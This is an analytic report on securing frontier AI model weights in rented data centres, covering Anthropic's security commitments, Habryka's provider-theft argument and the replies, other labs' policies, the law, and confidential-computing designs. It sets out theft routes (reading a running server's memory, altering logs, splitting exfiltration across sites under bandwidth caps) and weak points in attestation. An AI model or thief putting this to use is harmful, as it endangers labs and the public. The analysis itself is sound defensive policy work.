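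Anthropic may well be right that a jailbreak is more likely. But the small number of insiders doesn't limit the damage, because one of them could post the weights online. Theft is also harder to fix, because Anthropic could never recall a stolen file, whereas it planned to strengthen its defenses against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave a different reason for the exclusion, writing that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers would require investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Nine months earlier, it had argued that its models did not warrant this protection. Both statements may be true, but Anthropic's acknowledgment that it could not provide the protection is more informative for anyone judging how secure the weights are.

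### Whom Anthropic's controls restrain

The February report lists ten notable controls that protect the weights. The table sorts them by whom they restrain. The entries for the provider are inferences from how such controls normally work.

| Control | Anthropic's staff | Outside hackers | The provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the rate of outgoing data | Slow down a large copy | Slow down a large copy | Only for data sent over a limited connection |
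| A second employee approves access to weights | Yes | Yes, if they control only one account | No |
| Only approved software runs on employees' devices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware security keys for logging in | Little effect | Yes, especially against fake login pages | No |
| Only approved company devices can log in to systems with weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| No writing of weights to storage outside the protected area | Yes | Yes, if they use a stolen account | No; the provider's software helps enforce it |
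| Hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts | Little effect | Yes, by limiting the use of stolen logins | No; the provider's software probably enforces it |
| Separate networks for systems of different sensitivity | Yes | Yes | Little effect; the provider runs the physical network |
| Central monitoring for suspicious activity | Yes | Yes | Only if the provider shares its logs |
| Sensitive requests allowed only from approved networks | Yes | Yes | No; the provider's software helps enforce it |

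Nearly all of Anthropic's ten controls restrain its own employees or someone who has taken over their accounts. This is sensible, because stolen passwords and infected laptops are common ways into a company. But none of the controls is aimed mainly at a compute provider's technicians or network administrators.

A provider may have its own versions of these controls, as Anthropic's 2025 rule for partners requires. For example, Amazon might require two people to approve access to its copy of Claude on Bedrock. The February list doesn't cover such arrangements, so it is only weak evidence about them.

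Anthropic's earlier plans were broader in one respect. In October 2024 it planned to sweep its premises regularly for intruders and hidden surveillance devices, and to have hired attackers test its physical security, according to its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). RAND requires similar sweeps at SL3. Anthropic didn't specify whether "physical premises" included rented data centers.

### How much time a limit on outgoing data buys

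Limits on outgoing data are the control most specific to AI, because they rely on a model's large size. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and experimental. It hoped to lower them over time until even a thief who had broken into most of its other systems would find it very difficult to copy a whole model unnoticed.

At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy a 2-terabyte model (16 trillion bits) in about 4.4 hours, and might finish overnight before anyone investigated an alarm. At 10 megabits per second, the copy would take 18.5 days. The table also shows the times for a version one-tenth the size, which RAND advises labs to plan for.

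| Limit on outgoing data | Full model (2 terabytes) | Reduced version (200 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 5 percent of the full model per year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |

Anthropic has not published its limits on outbound data rates. A limit of 10 megabits per second would constrain a busy site, because the model's answers use the same bandwidth. At four bytes per token, that connection could carry about 310,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 10,000 simultaneous conversations at 30 tokens a second, before encryption and other overhead. A site that serves millions of people would need a higher limit or a separate outbound channel that carries only answers.

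Using many providers makes the limits harder to apply. If a thief got into five sites and copied a fifth of the model from each, the theft would take less than four days instead of 18.5. The lab also has to send every new model to all its clouds, so it needs at least one approved route that can carry the whole file quickly. An attacker who gained control of that route could avoid the limits.

These limits, like the cap RAND suggests, don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, though the thief would also need the key if the files on it were encrypted. Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and described the current limits as preparation for that.

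### SL4 for the industry, ASL-3 for Anthropic

Anthropic's policy has since changed more fundamentally. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, separates what Anthropic itself plans to do from what it recommends for the industry. For the industry, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two kinds of model. The first could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new biological or chemical weapons. The second could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in sensitive fields, including AI itself.

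For the weapons models, Anthropic itself plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that automate research, it plans to run "moonshot" projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, log all critical AI development work, and have AI search the logs for threats. The moonshot projects had started by April 2026 and could lead to better security than SL4, but Anthropic has promised only to do the research, not to reach a particular level by a particular date.

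Anthropic does not promise SL4 because of competition. It argues that if one careful company paused to add protections while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a stronger argument against pausing development than against hiring more guards, which a lab can do while training models. Adding protections without pausing is harder in a rented data center. If SL4 required new buildings from several providers, a lab that waited for them before training its next model would in effect be pausing.

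Anthropic commits to delaying development in some circumstances, including when it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. Because several companies are close in capability, this condition may never be met.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also cover the insiders that ASL-3 leaves out. Once models can automate research, Anthropic thinks a lab should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It thinks a lab should restrain its chief executive too.

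Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that its models could not yet replace its researchers. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes a test that suggests they are getting closer. The test measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. An internal system called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. At the current pace of AI progress, Anthropic's models could reach the point where the company recommends SL4 before a provider could finish an SL4 building ordered today.

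The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required the company to document how models in a partner's environment would meet its security standard. The current version, 3.4, has no such clause, although Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as robust as before. The employee responsible for the policy must review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. That person could object to a cloud deal with poor security, but the policy sets no specific standard for a provider's buildings or staff.

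### The August 2026 Risk Report

In its second Risk Report, published in August 2026, Anthropic still aimed only for ASL-3, even though it had Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. thezvi objects that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and that Anthropic should not treat state attackers as out of scope.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarizes the report's appendix on model weights. According to the post, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states with new kinds of attack. The company also expects protecting weights to get harder, for three reasons. New computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity, which gives attackers more places to try. Attackers are improving faster than defenses. And as Anthropic makes it harder to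 misuse or imitate its models through its normal service, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

The remark about providers is a paraphrase, so Anthropic's own wording may be more qualified. It is consistent with Anthropic's deals, which extend beyond the hyperscalers to companies such as SpaceX, Akamai and Nscale. If the paraphrase is accurate, Anthropic has publicly acknowledged that buying from more providers increases the risk of theft. It would also suggest that the "equivalent security controls" Anthropic asks of partners are a minimum, and that some partners' security goes well beyond it.

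### Other labs' targets

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on weight security in 11 companies' policies. The policies differ in how clearly they identify the attackers a company plans to stop. The versions described below were published in 2025.

Google DeepMind used RAND's scale most directly. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommended security at about SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It recommended SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. Like Anthropic, DeepMind presented these as recommendations for the whole industry. But DeepMind can reach the higher levels more easily because Google designs its chips and owns many of its data centers, so Google can add a second checkpoint in its own building without negotiating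 a contract.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required security controls for models with "High" capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the types of control it would use, including access restrictions and outside audits, but did not commit to a RAND level. It is therefore hard to tell from the framework how strong an attacker OpenAI expects to stop, or what it would require of Oracle or CoreWeave.

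xAI's target was more specific. In August 2025 it aimed for security that would prevent a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing its critical model information. This is now relevant to Anthropic as well, because xAI is part of SpaceX, which rents Anthropic space at its Colossus sites. If SpaceX applies the same target to its tenants, neither company's published aims cover a state that targets Claude's weights there.

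In February 2025 Meta said that if a model posed a "critical" risk, it would stop developing it, limit access to a small number of experts, and protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI has a similar exception for impracticable security upgrades. The strength of both promises depends on how much cost and delay each company considers reasonable.

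### Legal duties in the EU and California

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for those models and their physical infrastructure, even if another company owns the infrastructure.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories must define which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code also calls for a register of every device and location that stores weights, encryption of stored weights, restricted entry to data centers, and regular inspections for unauthorized people or devices. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aims.

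A lab that rents its machines would need its provider's help with much of this. It could keep the register itself if it knew where every copy was, but a provider that runs the model or holds it under license may have it on machines the lab can't see. For inspections, the lab would need a contractual right to enter the building, or a provider willing to inspect and report back.

Anthropic has signed the code, whose coverage of insiders seems hard to reconcile with ASL-3. But the company says it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its own policy, so it may have stronger measures against insiders than its ASL-3 statements indicate.

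California's SB 53, which is mainly a disclosure law, has since January 2026 required large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". The weights of a model like Claude remain unreleased even when millions of people use it, because users see only its answers.

SB 53 doesn't specifically mention rented data centers or set a minimum level of security. But it covers both internal and external parties, so a developer can't leave out a provider's technicians by disputing which group they belong to. The developer could still satisfy the law with a fairly general description, and it may redact details to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets.

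### How much outsiders can check

GovAI, an AI governance research organization, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's new safety reports still largely rely on self-reporting. A company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses, so Anthropic's statement that it can't stop the most capable states is strong evidence. Its statement that it can stop most other attackers is weaker evidence, because customers and investors want to hear it.

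A lab can also be wrong about its own systems. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran traffic from its human feedback vendors without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed the exchanges it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

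The February 2026 report, published during those months, listed the filters among Anthropic's protections. In August the company raised its rating of that earlier risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic disclosed the failure voluntarily, which makes its reports more credible, but the failure had lasted almost a year in software that Anthropic controlled. A similar lapse in a provider's building, such as a door that guards routinely left open, would probably be even harder for Anthropic to notice.

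Outside reviewers can catch some errors. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. But that section covered the risks of AI that automates research, not the protection of weights.

Anthropic must arrange a full outside review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the redactions stop readers from judging the overall risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also request a review, but thezvi noted in August that it had not requested one. Anthropic chooses reviewers with experience in testing AI for dangerous capabilities and tendencies. They may know little about physical security, although Anthropic can give different sections to different specialists.

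By May 2025, outside auditors had examined the initial design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and suggested what the company called important improvements. Anthropic also hires experts to attack its systems. It has not published their findings in these reports, and its description of the tests mentions its own infrastructure and products but not its providers' sites.

Anthropic redacted some of the most relevant details. In its February report, it blacked out an entire appendix and part of a note on the rule that a second employee must approve access to weights. In August it again listed ten controls but redacted caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. The caveats might describe gaps that an attacker could use, which is a good reason to withhold them, but readers can't tell whether the missing text concerns a minor exception or an entire provider.

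Anthropic's policy also allows redactions that its contracts with other companies require. If a contract made a provider's security arrangements confidential, Anthropic might have to leave them out of a public report.

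## The argument that a lab can be no more secure than its provider

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security promise by keeping Claude's weights in other companies' data centers. The title of the post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, refers to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Habryka also made a more general claim, that an AI company can protect its weights at most as well as its compute providers do. The argument about Anthropic has four premises and a conclusion:

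1. Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Version 2.2 of its policy, then in force, lists them among the attackers that ASL-3 covers, and Habryka takes this to include teams working for Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centers that those three companies run.
3. A senior executive at one of the companies could order staff to give a team of spies almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
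4. A competent team with that access could copy the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably not keeping its promise.

Habryka inferred the second premise from the many cloud regions where customers can use Claude, and from the launch of Claude on a Microsoft service the same day. Availability is only indirect evidence of where the weights are. But according to Amazon's documents, the Bedrock models are in accounts that Amazon controls, and neither of the Anthropic employees who replied to Habryka denied that partners had the weights. The premise is well supported for Amazon and less well supported for Microsoft.

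For the third premise, Habryka suggested that the team could alter the entry logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine it had prepared. He thought Anthropic was unlikely to have access to the cameras or to tamperproof logs. Even with access, it would struggle to confirm that the cameras covered every machine, or that the servers were where the provider said they were.

The fourth premise relies partly on a paper about confidential computing that Anthropic published. The paper describes what a data center would need to keep weights secret from people with physical access to the machines. Habryka noted that most of these measures were not standard practice, and took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's providers did not have all of them in place. That inference is reasonable, but Anthropic may have arranged more with its own providers than it was asking of the industry.

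The replies raise three questions: what the policy promised, whether a provider could take the weights, and whether it would want to. Only the first two affect whether Anthropic kept its promise, because a promise to withstand an attacker can be broken even if that attacker never attacks. The third matters more for the actual risk.

### What Anthropic had promised

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including its partners' clouds. He said that Anthropic had made no exceptions, but that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 amendment, which excluded sophisticated insiders from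 ASL-3, addressed the concern.

Clinton's two answers are compatible, because Anthropic can apply the same standard everywhere even if that standard doesn't cover some attackers. But the second answer means the first was not an assurance that Claude's weights would be safe from a hostile executive at Amazon.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, thought the May amendment put the scenario out of scope. He cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and read "insider" as a term that could include people at a partner company. He considered this a natural category because anyone with authorized access is hard to guard against, whoever employs them. He also thought a company has its own reasons to keep that group small and well vetted.

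Habryka thought "insiders" meant Anthropic's employees, or at most its employees and contractors. He estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while he and others he asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights, and expected Anthropic's own insiders to outnumber those at partner companies.

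Habryka was counting everyone who could reach a machine that processes weights, which is how the policy defines a *sophisticated* insider, while Karnofsky was counting people with permission to access the weights themselves. Karnofsky acknowledged the difference and said he had asked around but still didn't know why the policy was worded that way.

This clarification made the promise more demanding. If the amendment excludes only people with authorized access to the weights, the promise still covers a technician who can open a server but isn't authorized to access them. Karnofsky agreed. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against partner employees with physical access but no authorized access to the weights. He added that this was not his decision to make, and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought the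 claim was unlikely to be true. Their exchange, which had begun as a dispute about a word, ended with them disagreeing about what a person with access to the hardware can do.

Habryka seems to have the better reading of the text. The policy's access test separates sophisticated insiders from basic ones, but it doesn't define who is an insider. The policy lists "internal employees" among the covered attackers, and it dealt with partners' environments in a separate clause. RAND's report on securing weights doesn't settle who counts as an insider either. One commenter found that it gives company employees as an example of insider threats, which suggests a wider category, but mentions only employees almost everywhere else.

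Habryka also considered whether the providers fell under another exception, for about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new kinds of attack. He doubted it because a company that owns the building wouldn't need a new kind of attack, and because many more than ten organizations are as skilled as Amazon or Google. The second point is debatable, since few companies employ as many security specialists as those two.

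The promise was also weaker than Habryka's summary of it. Anthropic said it would evaluate whether it was highly protected against "most attackers", and a lab could meet that standard and still be exposed to the three companies that own its servers. So even if premises 2 to 4 are true, it is unclear whether Anthropic broke its promise.

Anthropic could have removed much of this uncertainty by changing a few words. Habryka proposed three fixes, in order of preference: an explicit exception for major compute providers, a different word for the excluded group, and a clear definition of "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version.

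Anthropic completely rewrote the policy three months later. But its February 2026 Risk Report still listed corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 covers and defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights. The report did not specify whether a partner's staff count as insiders, so readers can't tell whether the protection against corporate espionage covers spies who work for the compute provider.

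### Whether a provider could take the weights

In a related discussion, Dave Kasten objected that Habryka had not explained which security controls would fail, or how. Kasten argued that companies often run software on machines they do not fully trust and compensate with other technical and organizational controls. For example, Anthropic could reduce the risk substantially by putting real effort into checking that Amazon's procedures against insiders were working.

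Kasten also believed that a server decrypts the weights only inside a locked-down hardware environment, using keys that a dedicated security module releases only when needed. As he understood it, the server sits in a building whose owner already guards against dishonest staff. The same providers run clouds for the US government's top-secret work, so he expected them to be among the best at stopping insiders. He conceded that Amazon and Microsoft employ former state hackers whose jobs once included defeating such protections.

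Habryka replied that the attack was simple. He said an executive could decide to get a copy of Claude and send someone to a running server to read the weights from its memory or from the connections between its chips. He said he had never spoken to anyone in computer security who thought an ordinary cloud data center could stop the people who run it from doing this. He offered Kasten 2-to-1 odds on the opinion of an independent expert they both trusted.

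Habryka also pointed out that the top-secret clouds are separate from the ordinary ones. Anthropic's February inventory supports him, because the only model it lists on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds is Claude Gov. The providers' experience with classified work may still improve security in their ordinary buildings, but it doesn't mean Claude's commercial customers use machines with the same protection.

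Another participant cited Amazon's Nitro System, which gives Amazon's operators no means of reading customer data, and argued that standing next to a server is different from having access to what is on it. This is a good answer to Habryka's suggestion that executives could probably log in to accounts on the machines. It is a weaker answer to his main point, because NCC Group's review of Nitro, which the participant relied on, did not cover attackers with physical access to a server.

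Karnofsky guessed that people who can log in to the same machines, but aren't authorized to access the weights, would find the weights quite difficult to extract, though he said he was not personally confident of this. Kasten's description of the hardware was his own understanding, which Anthropic had not confirmed. Nobody in the exchange gave test results from the machines that run Claude, so experiments on similar hardware are better evidence on this question than any of the replies.

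The two sides also had different attackers in mind. A lone technician might have a few minutes at an open server and would have to avoid the cameras. A team backed by an executive could remove a server for a month and replace the footage. Hardware that stops the technician may not stop the team, so Kasten could be right about most attackers while Habryka is right about the best-placed one.

### Whether a provider would want to

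Karnofsky doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft has a team whose job is to steal from partners with an executive's approval. He also doubted that executives would agree to such a theft, at least until AI is far more capable than it was in 2025. For the models ASL-3 was meant to protect, he worried mainly about individuals or small groups of terrorists, and thought stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough. A copy of Claude in Google's hands would add little to the danger from such people.

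Habryka agreed that such a theft was not particularly likely, but thought it was plausible. He gave a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a corporate espionage team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He offered no data for these guesses. The year ended in November 2026, and if nobody tried, that would be consistent with his forecast that an attempt was unlikely.

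Habryka's main comparison was with Volkswagen, which rigged its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests and paid heavily when regulators found out in 2015. He thought Volkswagen's managers had much less to gain than a company would from a rival's best model. The case shows that a large company can commit a serious fraud over several years. But Volkswagen was deceiving regulators about its own product, while a cloud company would be stealing from a customer, in a business that depends on customers' trust.

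The entrepreneur Max Hodak argued in a Twitter exchange with Habryka that Microsoft is deterred from stealing from its customers because it would lose far more in market value if caught than it could gain. The theft would almost certainly be a felony, executives could go to prison, and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act would give the victim powerful remedies. Hodak put the chance that Microsoft has a team attacking its own American customers at about zero.

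Habryka answered with a hypothetical in which 30 percent of a company's share price depends on having the best model, stealing the weights makes having it 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught is under 10 percent. The expected gain is then 0.30 × 0.10, or 3 percent of the company's value. At a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the theft would make financial sense if exposure cost the company less than 30 percent of its value.

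The result depends heavily on the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 50 percent, a loss of just 6 percent of the company's value would cancel the expected gain. The higher figure seems closer to the truth, because an executive couldn't do this alone. Staff would have to open the server and change the logs, and researchers would have to work with a model whose origin they would probably guess. If ten people each had an independent 5 percent chance of exposing the theft, the chance of exposure would be about 40 percent. Executives would also weigh their own risk of prison, which the share price doesn't reflect.

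Providers also differ in their motive to steal weights. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and already earn money by selling Claude. Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models, so it would have little reason to steal those. SpaceX owns xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, and probably has more use for Claude's weights than Amazon does, but stealing them would risk its large contract with Anthropic. Habryka did not discuss SpaceX because it began hosting Claude only in 2026.

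Theft ordered by an executive is therefore probably the least likely way for weights to leave a provider's building. A bribed technician or a foreign government's spy on the staff has none of a large company's reasons not to steal them. Such a person would have much less time and freedom than a team backed by an executive, but the same hardware has to stop both.

### When another layer makes up for a weak one

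Habryka's general claim resembles the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, which is true of a chain because breaking any one link is enough. The same reasoning applies to a lab's choice of sites, since a thief can pick the worst-guarded one. But the thief may have to get past several defenses at that site, and then a strong defense can make up for a weak one.

Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting hands on a running server, and a 20 percent chance of extracting the weights from it afterward. The chance that both happen is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 percent. If the hardware gave no protection at all, the chance would be the full 10 percent, and the lab's weights would be exactly as safe as the provider's building. Habryka's claim is right in that second case. (All these figures are only illustrations.)

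The multiplication also assumes that the attacker has to defeat each defense separately. An executive at the provider who controls the guards, the entry logs and the firmware updates might switch off several of them with one decision. Defenses that the provider doesn't control are therefore the best candidates for making up for its weak security.

The lab's simplest option is to encrypt its stored weights and keep the keys. *Decoupling for Security* (2023) recommends this kind of separation for cloud computing in general, limiting what each party knows because people who know less can do less harm. It argues that customers can regain control of their security while keeping the benefits of the cloud. Encryption works well for stored files and transfers but not for weights in use, so the lab still has to trust something inside the provider's building.

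Attestation is meant to reduce that trust, but the security developer who blogs as mjg59 points out that the customer first has to know that the key behind a signed report is genuine. On a physical machine, a certificate traces the key back to the manufacturer of the chip that signed the report, but on a cloud machine the customer typically gets the key from the provider's own systems and so still has to trust the provider. A lab can avoid this problem if it can obtain and check a certificate that leads back to the chipmaker.

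Decoys are another option. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights in its systems that would set off an alarm if anyone accessed them. This could catch a provider's employee searching storage without knowing which files were real, but it would do little against someone who already knew which server was running Claude and read its memory directly.

In an April 2026 incident, one layer of security made up for a weakness in another. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at Anthropic's data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. The key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody accessed the weights. The weakness in the vendors' platform let the contractors send requests to the models,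 but other defenses protected the weights. It is harder to protect the weights from a cloud provider, because it has the machines as well as a connection to them.

Anthropic describes its security program as layers that prevent attacks, detect them in progress, and contain them afterward. Because nobody can take back stolen weights, the layers that make up for a weak provider mostly have to work before an attacker finishes copying the weights.

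### Why a large provider may be the safer host

Even where Habryka's claim holds, it only sets an upper limit on a lab's security, and that limit may be higher than the lab could reach alone. Suppose a provider's building would stop 99 of every 100 theft attempts, and a building run by the lab would stop 95. The lab can do no better than 99 in the provider's building, but leaving would still be a mistake.

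Amazon, Google and Microsoft are probably ahead because they have long experience and spread the cost over many customers. A lab that took over its own buildings would have to recruit guards, vet technicians and learn to run a large site, while its security staff were also protecting its offices, code and laptops.

Using a provider can also improve security by dividing access between two companies. The provider's technicians can touch the servers but should not have the lab's keys or passwords, while the lab's engineers have the passwords but may never enter the building. Some kinds of theft would then require a dishonest person at both companies. If the lab ran everything, one well-placed employee might have both kinds of access, or know a colleague who did. The division is weaker on Bedrock, where Amazon runs both the servers and the software.

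A large cloud also hides its customers to some extent. A technician replacing a part in a hall of identical servers may not know which customer is using them, which makes a particular model, such as Claude, harder to find and steal. This helps less for AI than for ordinary computing, because a frontier model needs many expensive chips in one place, and staff can easily guess who has rented a whole building of them.

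These advantages apply mainly to attackers from outside the provider and to its junior staff. They don't protect a lab from the provider's executives, who command the guards. But executives have strong reasons not to steal, so a lab that left Amazon to avoid the risk from them would probably be weakening its protection against more likely attackers. A lab might reach a different answer if it was comparing its own building with that of a young company such as Nscale.

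### One provider or many

OpenAI's last exclusive terms with Microsoft ended in April 2026, and Anthropic already spreads Claude across many companies. If each provider independently has the same chance *p* of losing the weights in a year, the chance of at least one loss among *n* providers is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table assumes for illustration that *p* is 2 percent, but nobody has published a reliable estimate. The last column gives the annual risk each provider would need to have for the lab's total to stay at 2 percent.

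| Providers | At least one loss in a year | At least one loss in five years | Yearly risk per provider that keeps the total at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 26.1% | 0.67% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 45.5% | 0.34% |

Losing the weights once does the full damage, so the first two columns of results matter most. A lab with six providers would be nearly six times as likely to lose its weights in a given year as a lab with one. Over five years, a common length for these contracts, its chance of losing them would be close to 50%.

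The risks are not fully independent, though. Providers often use the same NVIDIA chips, and a lab runs much of the same software everywhere, so one flaw could expose every site at once. An attacker who took over the system that sends out new models could steal them regardless of how many clouds received them. Suppose half of the 2 percent comes from such shared causes. The chance of at least one loss with six providers would then be about 6.8 percent a year rather than 11.4, because a shared flaw doesn't become more likely with each new contract.

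Providers also differ in how secure they are. If five providers each have a 1 percent risk, the total risk is 4.9 percent. Adding a sixth with a 10 percent risk raises the total to 14.4 percent. These figures probably understate the effect of a weak provider, since a skilled attacker would look for the weakest site and concentrate on it.

The number of companies is also a rough measure of the number of buildings. One hyperscaler may run a model in dozens of data centers, each with its own guards and repair crews. A lab that moves a fixed amount of computing from ten Microsoft buildings to five Microsoft and five Oracle ones still has ten buildings to protect, but the move adds a second company's executives, managers and software, and a second set of contracts to enforce. If one provider's staff discover an attack and warn the lab, the other sites may become safer.

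Ending exclusivity also changes who has a reason to steal the weights. While Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider, it owned part of OpenAI and had a right to use its models. A newer provider may have neither a stake in the lab nor a right to its models. Such a provider has more to gain from a theft and less to lose if the lab's value falls, although most specialist GPU clouds don't train frontier models and would have little use of their own for the weights.

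In return, a lab with several providers gains some bargaining power. It can credibly threaten to place its next order elsewhere if a provider refuses to add a checkpoint or allow an inspection. It can also shut down a site it no longer trusts without shutting down its whole service, a step a lab with only one provider might hesitate to take on suspicion alone. But take-or-pay terms and the chip shortage make both options costly.

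A lab would also need large security gains from its bargaining power to offset the extra exposure. Under the table's assumptions, a lab that went from one provider to three would need to cut the risk at each by two-thirds to be as safe as before, and a lab that went from one to six would need to cut it by five-sixths. Labs have not publicly reported improvements on that scale.

A lab could get more from the same bargaining power by offering the contract for its most capable model only to the two providers that accept the strictest terms. It could use the other four for work that doesn't need those weights. If each provider carries a 2 percent yearly risk, using two instead of six would lower the combined risk from 11.4 percent to 4.0 percent. Anthropic already has models it could place with less strict providers. In February 2026, it did not require ASL-3 protection for Claude Haiku 4.5,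 and it used various small models for narrow jobs such as detecting misuse.

But the most capable models are often the ones customers want most. Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking ability, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the widely available Fable 5 has identical weights and differs only in its broader filters. A thief who copied Fable 5 from any site would therefore also have Mythos 5, and could run it without the filters. To keep those weights with only two providers, Anthropic would have to serve all of Fable 5's customers from their machines.

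## Experiments on protecting weights from whoever holds the machine

Habryka and the people who replied to him disagreed about what someone with physical access to a running server can do. Confidential computing is the main technical attempt to keep that person from doing much. The processor encrypts the memory it uses and blocks even the machine's operating system from reading it. Since 2025, several teams have measured how much this slows AI chips. Other teams have broken the protection with equipment that costs less than $1,000.

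### From an encrypted file to a running model

The paper Habryka cited is Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Pattern Labs is an AI security company, and "inference" means running a finished model. The paper is a design rather than an experiment. It assumes that an attacker controls the network, the storage and all of the server except one protected area. The weights then reach the chips in six steps:

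1. The lab encrypts the finished weights and puts the file in the provider's ordinary storage. A key service, a system that controls who may use a key, holds the key.
2. The provider's server loads an approved program into the protected area, and the processor computes a fingerprint of that program.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint and the public key. This is attestation.
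4. The key service checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprint matches the approved program.
5. If both checks succeed, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the program in the protected area can open it.
6. The program decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips over an encrypted connection.

The chips still need the weights decrypted, because calculating on encrypted data is not yet practical for large models. In NVIDIA's version, each AI chip also has its own signing key from the factory, and a verification service checks the reports from the main processor and the AI chip together. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, this check normally happens once, at startup, so it adds no delay to individual answers.

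The security of the weights depends heavily on where the key service runs. The provider's own key service is the easiest to use, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider could bypass its rules. A thief who took over the lab's administrator account could also rewrite the rules and decrypt the weights. Running the key service on the lab's own machine avoids both problems, but the lab must then secure it and check the signed reports correctly, which is difficult engineering. The strictest option is to run the key service inside the protected area, so the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this.

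The program in the protected area also has to be trustworthy, since it handles the decrypted weights. The lab and the provider should both be able to read its source code and rebuild it, to confirm that the running version contains nothing extra. When someone finds a flaw in the program, the key service has to stop accepting the old version. Otherwise an attacker could run that version and use the flaw to obtain the weights.

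Labs limit outgoing data to slow the theft of a large model, but those limits would not protect its key, which is typically only 32 bytes long. A thief who already had the encrypted file would need only the key to decrypt the weights. The lab should therefore guard the encrypted file too, even though the design allows it to be kept in ordinary cloud storage.

### What the provider still has to guarantee

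The provider has to supply processors that isolate the protected area in hardware, because it could bypass software-only isolation. It has to keep the report-signing keys secret and make sure the measurements are correct. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend limits on the provider's own operators, such as those in Amazon's Nitro System.

For models that need SL4 or SL5, the paper repeats RAND's condition that the protected area must withstand physical attacks. But it classes such attacks, along with hardware altered before delivery, among the risks a lab inherits from its suppliers. Its main advice about these risks is to watch for newly published flaws and install fixes quickly. It sets no requirements for guards, locks or cameras.

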